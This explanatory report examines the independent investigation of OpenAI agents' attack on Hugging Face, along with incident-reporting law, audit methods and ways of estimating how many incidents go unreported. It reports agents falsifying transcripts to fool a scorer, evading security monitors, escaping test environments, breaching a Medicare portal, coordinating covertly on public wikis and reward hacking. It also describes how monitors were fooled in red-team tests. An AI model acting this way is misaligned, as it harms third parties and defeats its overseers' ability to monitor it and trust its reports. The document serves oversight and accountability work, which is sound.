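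Some records were missing altogether. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. To test their coverage, they randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity. A sample of that size can't establish much more, because even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3 per cent of the roughly 63,000 text messages, or 1,900, could have come from agents missing from the dataset.

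### How independent the investigation was

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they value at about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they would examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.

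There is a good case that these terms were too restrictive. The period covered did not include the message boards of May or the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The terms also left out the questions on which a company has most to gain from a favourable answer: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, and whether OpenAI had investigated and responded properly.

The investigators' access was also limited. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI also withheld some information about how that model was trained and used. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, so they had to paraphrase others.

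The investigators also acknowledge something like the "soft pressure" that Saurous described. They knew a damaging report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

To its credit, OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, which it said were unredacted. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but it agreed that they could say publicly whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it hadn't, except where the report noted it. Regulators should insist on such a statement in any investigation where the developer controls the final text.

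OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, including some they already had. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts, all chosen by the company under investigation.

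Reading the material may have been the least independent part of the investigation. The three investigators had far too much to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages and made several errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an attacker had behaved deceptively. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

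The investigators can't rule out that Sol deliberately misled them, although they saw no sign of it. Their finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans therefore deserves less confidence than their count of messages. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about deception, but its report drew partly on the investigation, so the agreement adds little evidence.

The investigation provides good independent evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but almost none of how well OpenAI handled the warnings.

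### What a root-cause investigation would need

On 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating a model's propensities after an incident. Three topics in the proposal fell outside the investigation at OpenAI: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The gaps in this case suggest what access investigators would need to cover those topics and the company's own conduct:

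| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Was this part of a pattern? | transcripts from other tests and training runs, over a period that the investigators choose |
| Would the agents have done something worse? | the model itself, in a secure environment where the investigators can run new tests |
| How did the behaviour arise? | training tasks, the rewards given for them, and earlier versions of the model |
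| Did the company respond properly? | alerts, internal messages, and interviews with the staff who decided whether to stop the tests |

OpenAI has partly answered the question about training. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings beyond permitted limits more often as training went on. Some agents were rewarded for this, which encouraged the behaviour. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. These admissions are fairly credible because they don't flatter the company.

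OpenAI's reassurances need more checking. It says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in its public products. OpenAI attributes this result to the ChatGPT set-up in one part of its report and to the set-up for Codex, its coding tool, in another, though both parts appear to describe the same experiment. METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to test either claim. A regulator could ask for the test data or have a government institute repeat the experiment.

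### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Only California's law was then in force. The breach caused no deaths or injuries and nowhere near $1 billion of damage, so only the deception category could apply. It has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena wrote before the August reports, which change part of the analysis:

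| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | Evidence from August |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | possible, but nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions | agents falsified records and tried to evade automated security checks |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | arguably met, since the test was for exploiting software | nothing that changes this view |
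| The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | the hardest to satisfy, given the limited harm | OpenAI calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" |

Much depends on whether an automated scorer counts as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", because the agents falsified their transcripts mainly to fool the scorer. OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false score could leave a dangerous model with weak protection. That is a reason to count the scorer as a control, although one could argue that it only marks answers. Automated security checks are controls in the ordinary sense, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading them, including OpenAI's own.

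The third condition is still difficult to judge. The breach was far from catastrophic, and Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential for harm to some extent. But OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals to use the same approach. A company could not easily publish that assessment and also tell a regulator that the incident had demonstrated no material increase in risk. On the August evidence, the breach probably met the first two conditions and may well have met the third.

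The deadline is just as uncertain. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, its report was due by 4 August. But OpenAI could argue that it hadn't discovered a *reportable* incident until it knew about the deception. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to resolve disputed questions about deception and risk before it knows whether it must report, even though reporting is meant to help answer such questions.

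They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or reveal a security failure, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report once it had dealt with the emergency. This would suit the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI knew on 20 July that its agents were probably involved but needed weeks to work out what they had done.

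The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one unless OpenAI or the state reveals it. A report could also have met the law's minimum requirements without mentioning the number of agents, the warnings since May or the falsified records.

### California's allegations

The most detailed official claims about the breach come from Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping the test environment. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

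OpenAI's own August report supports part of this. Two weeks before the attack, staff had linked an alert to agents' unauthorised activity and let the test continue. This doesn't establish whether OpenAI ignored the danger or failed to recognise it, or support Bonta's broader claim that the cause was a culture that put growth ahead of safety. To prove either, the state would probably need internal messages and testimony from the staff involved, which the METR and Redwood Research investigation was not set up to examine.

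The number of other incidents is also unclear. CBS News quotes Bonta as saying that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", while *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports at least 80 others. The counts may differ by only one, but they mean little until the state explains what it counts as an incident.

A trial could produce official findings about what OpenAI knew and when, but a settlement might leave OpenAI's own report as the main evidence on that question.

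## Auditing how a developer finds and reports incidents

An audit examines the process a developer uses to detect and report incidents, whereas an investigation reconstructs a single incident. An auditor checks what the developer's monitoring detects, which alerts reach a person, who decides whether the law requires a report, and whether the filed report matches the records. The findings are relevant to every incident the process handles, including those nobody outside the company knows about.

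An auditor reviewing OpenAI's recent alerts in early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face began, might have questioned the decision to let a test continue after the 27 June alert.

### Following events through to reports

An auditor can start by tracing each report the developer has filed back to the original logs, alerts and staff messages. The developer has probably filed few reports, so the auditor can check them all. These checks expose false statements, missing details and late filing. For example, California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the auditor should find the first message in which an employee recognised what had happened and compare its date with the date of the report.

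Tracing backwards can't reveal incidents that the developer never reported. To look for those, the auditor draws a random sample of internal alerts and follows each one forward to see how staff dealt with it and whether they should have filed a report. This exposes alerts that staff wrongly dismissed or never read. The sample has to come from the monitors' original output, because software may discard some alerts before anyone sees them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it occasionally updates its filters without measuring whether they now miss more harmful cases. Anthropic also hasn't extensively evaluated the stages at which software summarises alerts and people review them.

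Some events reach lawyers or senior safety staff, who decide that the company need not report them. The auditor should read all of these decisions, with the reasons staff gave at the time. The decisions may show that the company interprets the law too narrowly, for instance by concluding that falsified transcripts don't count as deception because the agents meant to fool only an automated scorer. They may also show that the people who want to release a model have the final say on reporting. If the company keeps no record of these decisions, the auditor should report that as a failing.

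Auditors can also plant harmless test events, such as a scripted agent that tries to copy a dummy file labelled as model weights. This exposes gaps in the monitoring and shows how long an alert takes to reach someone with the authority to report it. The people who review alerts shouldn't know about the test, but a few senior staff need to, so that the company doesn't report a fictitious incident to the state.

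METR did something similar at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing one software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, and the monitors were then much less likely to check it. A bug also left subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when METR had warned them of the attack. METR's account doesn't mention testing what happened after an alert, the stage at which OpenAI's staff let the June test continue.

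### What a sample of alerts can establish

Suppose an auditor picks 60 closed alerts at random and finds no wrongly dismissed incidents. If a share *p* of all closed alerts were wrongly dismissed incidents, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.9 per cent, so 4.9 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. For a clean sample of *n* alerts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. With 300 alerts, it is about 1 per cent. Finding one wrongly dismissed incident among the 60 would raise the bound from 4.9 to about 7.7 per cent.

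An error rate of 1 per cent may still be bad, because most alerts are likely to be false alarms. Suppose a company closed 10,000 alerts in a year and reported five incidents. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean that it missed 100 of the 105 reportable incidents its monitors flagged, or 95 per cent. An auditor should therefore also state the bound as a number of incidents, next to the number the company reported.

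A simple random sample is also likely to miss rare errors. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 closed alerts concerned reportable incidents. A sample of 300 would have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If eight of the ten were among 1,000 alerts about agents with internet access or security credentials, taking 250 of the 300 from that group would raise the chance to about 90 per cent. The auditor should take the other 50 from the remaining alerts, in case the reportable incidents are not where the auditor expects them.

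None of these figures covers events that raised no alert, because they all come from samples of alerts. As Charnock and colleagues point out, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning didn't run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who checked every alert from those monitors would therefore have learned nothing about the attack.

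Planted events provide some evidence about what the monitors miss. If the monitors catch 45 out of 50, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the catch rate is about 79 to 96 per cent. But the result depends heavily on which events the auditor plants. Anthropic found that its training monitors reliably detected about 90 per cent of known "reward hacks", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. It then let a model see the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite the hacks, and about 40 per cent of the hacks tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. An auditor should still plant some events designed to avoid detection, since OpenAI's agents tried to evade security checks in July.

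The auditor can also read a random sample of activity that raised no alert, although serious incidents may be too rare to appear in the sample.

### Access and levels of assurance

All of these checks depend on what the auditor can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

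- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
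- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

The sampling calculation assumes that the auditor has a complete list of alerts. At AAL-1 the auditor might have to accept the company's own list, while at AAL-2 the auditor would have more opportunity to compare it with other records, such as the monitoring software's counts. The auditor would need something like AAL-4 to rule out that the company had deliberately deleted alerts, so for now a clean audit is better evidence against carelessness than against fraud.

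Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors get access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and level of assurance. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a finding about incident reporting might lapse when the company replaces its monitoring software.

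Charnock and colleagues set out a more detailed design for embedded assessments. Evaluators would normally work in the developer's offices, with access similar to that of employees who assess similar risks. The developer could refuse a request for information only if it gave the evaluators a specific reason. The evaluators would examine at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls it places on them, and whether the models behave as intended.

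The paper recommends continuous assessment, because monitoring systems change constantly, and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not redact findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body. As the practice matures, they would also take them to a government body if the developer's oversight failed.

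The monitoring part of the design covers whether staff review alerts quickly enough to prevent harm. An auditor of incident reporting would also have to check whether staff then made the right decision about notifying the state.

### What Illinois and California require

When Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, auditors must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis that also covers the Illinois law. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and explain the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. Developers that break the law face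 penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

The audit covers incident reporting only as far as the developer's safety framework does, and the law doesn't require the framework to include sampling of alerts or planted tests. An auditor might therefore satisfy the law by reading the company's procedures and interviewing managers. A regulator who wants a more thorough audit could press developers to add sampling and planted tests to their frameworks, because the auditor would then have to check whether the company had carried them out.

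An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators dropped the requirement in 2025. The two laws the state passed in September 2026 regulate auditors instead (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
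|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | yes, every year, if revenue exceeds $500 million | no | no |
| What the law does | makes developers hire an independent auditor | lets the state designate expert "independent verification organisations" | makes auditors of compliance with state law register |
| Key date | audits from 1 January 2028 | criteria due by 1 January 2028 | registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
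| Who gets the full audit report? | the state can obtain it | not specified | the developer |

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That should include a developer's process for reporting incidents under SB 53. The auditor must state which matters within the audit's scope it didn't assess and describe any material gaps in its access or evidence. A regulator should probably read those disclosures first. But AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to send the report to the state, so California's Office of Emergency Services would have to ask the developer for it.

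The law also has rules on auditors' independence. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. They may not assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final law leaves that out, so an auditor could start work there as soon as the audit ends. By contrast, certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

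### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Both companies have begun to act on these promises, but neither has announced an assessment that looks specifically at how it reports incidents.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. By that standard,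 Accenture is a poor choice to judge whether Anthropic should have reported an incident.

In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. METR published a separate study in November, based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, but it concerned how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

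OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It gives each evaluator access to some of its researchers' resources, depending on what the assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Apollo's part is the most relevant to incident reporting. A team of six will spend four months testing several claims, including one that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use. If Apollo finds such an attempt, a regulator could check whether OpenAI reported it as a critical safety incident or had a good reason not to.

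Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction could still be a serious obstacle in an audit of reporting decisions, because when staff leave no written reasons for not reporting an incident, a conversation may be the only evidence of why they decided not to.

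Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever side is right, an auditor there would be wise to rely on written records as well as interviews.

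### Objections to audits

Critics question whether an auditor can be independent when it is paid by the company it audits. An auditor that hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor, and SB 813 lets verification organisations charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation.

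Even an auditor that takes no payment, such as METR, depends on developers for access. Letting the state choose the auditor, as in California's November proposals, would probably reduce this dependence more than changing who pays.

Developers object that auditors may leak secrets or create legal trouble. Other industries have ways to protect secrets. For example, European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. Legal trouble is harder to avoid. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might limit what its auditors write down to reduce the risk of a similar order.

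Charnock and colleagues reply that developers must largely accept this risk, because exposing problems is part of the purpose. They also suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This is less convincing, because a developer could use such a clause to hide the finding that it had failed to report an incident. At a minimum, the contract should require the auditor to tell the regulator about the withdrawal.

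Auditors are also scarce. Trade groups that opposed AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects such a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents.

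Krell's point is fair for a full assessment of a lab's safety, but an audit of incident reporting is a smaller job. Much of it is tracing records, comparing dates and sampling decisions, which accounting firms do routinely. They would need AI specialists mainly to design the planted tests and judge difficult alerts. AB 1405 makes it easier for accounting firms to do this work by letting licensed accountants meet most of its requirements through their own profession's standards. Using more firms would also give regulators more independent evidence than relying on METR for tests, investigations and audits.

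The last objection is that audits check compliance rather than safety, and a company can comply with a commitment that requires little of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it difficult to tell what would break a commitment. Companies have revised their frameworks since then, but an auditor in Illinois could still face similarly unclear wording.

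The objection is weaker for incident reporting, because the law defines what a developer must report. But the legal definition is so narrow that a company could have a perfect reporting process and still tell the state about very few of its serious failures. An auditor could therefore sort the sampled events twice, first under the legal definition and then under a broader one, such as the one Arnold and Llerena propose. If a company had no critical safety incidents in a year but 40 events that met the broader definition, the regulator would learn about a problem that the law doesn't require anyone to report.

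## Finding unreported incidents by comparing sources

An auditor needs the developer's cooperation to look for unreported incidents. In 2026, however, outside researchers found some of OpenAI's unreported incidents without its cooperation, because the agents involved had left messages on public websites. A regulator can use such discoveries by keeping one list of incidents that developers reported and another of incidents found in other ways. Any incident that appears only on the second list needs an explanation. Under certain conditions, the regulator can also use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither.

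### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on web-research tasks began using public wikis as message boards. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline. The agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, on 24 May. A moderator noticed and started cleaning up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

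After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from a group called the Nightingale collective asked an AI model what kinds of websites AI agents might be able to write to, then searched sites of those kinds. They found the DseWiki posts in late August, according to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. In the posts, the agents shared ways to cheat on their tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

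The group published its findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Some staff may have known since June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it had found out.

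The second case left no public trace for researchers to find. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems failed to detect the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own account, reports that the company found it in mid-August while reviewing older training and test activity after the Hugging Face attack.

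OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. Services Australia referred the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity service, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent read patients' records.

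| | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 24 May to 2 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI became aware | weeks before 4 September, possibly in June | mid-August |
| Outsiders became aware | late August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| Authority notified | European Commission, date not public | Services Australia, 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 4 September, by researchers | 23 September, by the prime minister |

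OpenAI took eight weeks to find the breach and almost four more weeks to tell Australia about it. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

By 9 September, researchers had found at least 12 more sites with signs of the wiki agents, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. One was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, which the agents edited nearly 30 times between May and July. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the total at 14 or more, but warned that much of the activity had not been independently confirmed and that most of the new sites had not been traced to a particular company. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported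 that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Wikimedia discovered this activity itself, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*.

The number of known incidents rose quickly partly because people had started looking for them. The Hugging Face attack prompted both the Nightingale search and the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare breach. A regulator who plotted incidents by disclosure date would see a surge in September, although much of the activity took place in May and June.

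A developer that has said nothing publicly may still have told a regulator. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when. Such reports go to authorities and not to the public, as TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. Before the Commission's confirmation, outsiders could easily have counted the case as unreported. Only an authority that holds the confidential reports can properly compare them with the incidents found through other sources.

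### What the Axios count includes

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. Her unnamed sources defined an incident very broadly, as any case in which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, creating a message board or trying to bypass a monitor.

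The count mixes real-world events with internal tests, some of which resembled red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. It includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Mills also explains that the total can be this large because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. For example, 20,000 incidents in 500,000 runs would mean a problem in 4 per cent of them.

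The figure therefore doesn't mean that developers have hidden tens of thousands of reportable incidents. If one in 1,000 of 20,000 incidents met a legal definition, 20 would be reportable, and if one in 20,000 did, only one would be. A regulator could estimate the number by having auditors classify a random sample of the incidents, as they would with internal alerts. Developers would also have to say how many of the incidents happened outside a test, since those are most likely to have affected other people.

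### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count wild animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then return for a second catch. If 40 per cent of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 40 per cent of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning can apply to incidents. Suppose developers reported 12 incidents in a year, outside sources found 15, and 6 appear on both lists. That makes 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 known incidents. Developers reported 6 of the 15 that outsiders found, or 40 per cent. If they reported 40 per cent of all incidents, their 12 reports imply a total of 30.

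Statisticians usually adjust this calculation because it tends to give too high a total when the lists are short. With *n*₁ incidents on the first list, *n*₂ on the second and *m* on both, the Chapman estimate is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (13 × 16 / 7) − 1, or about 29.

The estimate suggests that about eight incidents are on neither list. Its standard error is the square root of (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)), which is about 5 here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 18 to 39 for the total, but the total can't be lower than the 21 incidents already known. A common alternative, which treats the number of undiscovered incidents as log-normal, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 23 to 47.

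The estimate works only if both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and the regulator recognises every event that appears on both. An incident's presence on one list must also not affect its chance of being on the other, which will rarely be true of AI incidents.

### When the estimate is too low

Some incidents are much easier to notice than others, and these tend to end up on both lists. Suppose that 60 incidents really happened, 20 of them conspicuous and 40 obscure:

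| | Total | Reported by developers | Found by outsiders | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Obscure | 40 | 2 | 3 | about 0 |
| All | 60 | 12 | 15 | about 6 |

The regulator would see the same lists as before, so it would again estimate a total of 29, less than half the true number, and could not detect the mistake from the lists.

Developers and outsiders can also influence each other. If a developer reports an incident only because a newspaper is about to write about it, the overlap grows and the estimated total falls. The regulator can reduce this problem by counting only reports that a developer filed before the incident became public and before any outsider asked about it. This is one reason the date of OpenAI's report to the Commission matters.

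Two outside searches may not be independent of each other either. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher who found further sites, gave Nightingale's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. This was a sensible way to find more traces of the same agents, but a large overlap between the two lists wouldn't mean that they covered nearly everything, because both searches would miss agents that wrote differently. METR's list of 44 incidents is also not fully independent of the developers, since more than half its cases came from them.

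### When the estimate is too high

The estimate is off in the other direction when the two lists cover different kinds of event. Outsiders can search public websites but can't see an agent attacking its developer's internal systems. Developers can see both kinds of activity, but the law may not require them to report what happens on a wiki. TNW argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the EU's reporting categories. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events at all.

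Suppose there were 40 incidents, half on developers' internal systems and half on the open web. Developers report ten of the internal incidents and two of the web incidents. Outsiders find 15 of the web incidents and none of the internal ones. The lists again contain 12 and 15 incidents, but we would expect only one or two incidents to appear on both by chance. The Chapman estimate would be 103 if one incident overlapped and 68 if two did, both far above the true total of 40.

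A regulator could avoid some of this error by estimating the number of each kind of incident separately. In this example, however, it could not estimate the number of internal incidents, because outsiders had found none. Only one or two web incidents would appear in both sources, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

### When almost nothing is on both lists

With a small overlap, a single event can change the result dramatically. The table keeps the lists at 12 and 15 incidents and changes only the number on both:

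| On both lists | Known incidents | Estimated total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 29 | 5 |
| 5 | 22 | 34 | 8 |
| 2 | 25 | 68 | 27 |
| 1 | 26 | 103 | 52 |
| 0 | 27 | 207 | 137 |

The last row is particularly misleading. The simple calculation would divide by zero, and the Chapman version avoids this only because it adds one to the overlap. For lists of this length, 207 is the highest total the formula can produce, so it would give the same answer even if there had been 5,000 incidents. With no overlap, a regulator should give the number of known incidents and say that the lists can't be used to estimate the rest.

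Clerical errors matter for the same reason. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, dates the wiki activity to spring 2024, two years too early. A regulator who matched incidents by date could count the entry and OpenAI's report as two separate incidents. That would remove one incident from the overlap and add one to the known total.

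Counting rules can distort the comparison even more. The German wiki and the sites that researchers found afterwards could count as one incident, because the same group of agents seems to have used many of them, or as more than a dozen, because each site has a different owner. If the developer reports one incident and outsiders list 13, the overlap between their lists is weak evidence of how much the developer left out.

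### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have compared incident reports with other evidence for much longer. Staff are supposed to report patient harm through an internal system, and researchers can check those reports against patients' medical records.

*"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compared three ways of finding harm from medical care in 795 patient records from three large US hospitals. The first was voluntary reporting by staff. The second was a set of automated indicators based on billing codes. In the third, trained reviewers searched the records for "triggers", such as an order for an antidote, which suggest that something may have gone wrong. They then read further to see whether the patient had been harmed, and a doctor confirmed their findings.

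Staff voluntarily reported 4 events, the automated indicators detected 35, and the record review found 354, almost 90 times as many as staff reported. The study covered only three hospitals, so that ratio may not be typical, but it is too large to dismiss as chance.

The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the records of a national sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 and found about 300 harmful events. For a follow-up study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the office asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event. It estimated that the hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the events.

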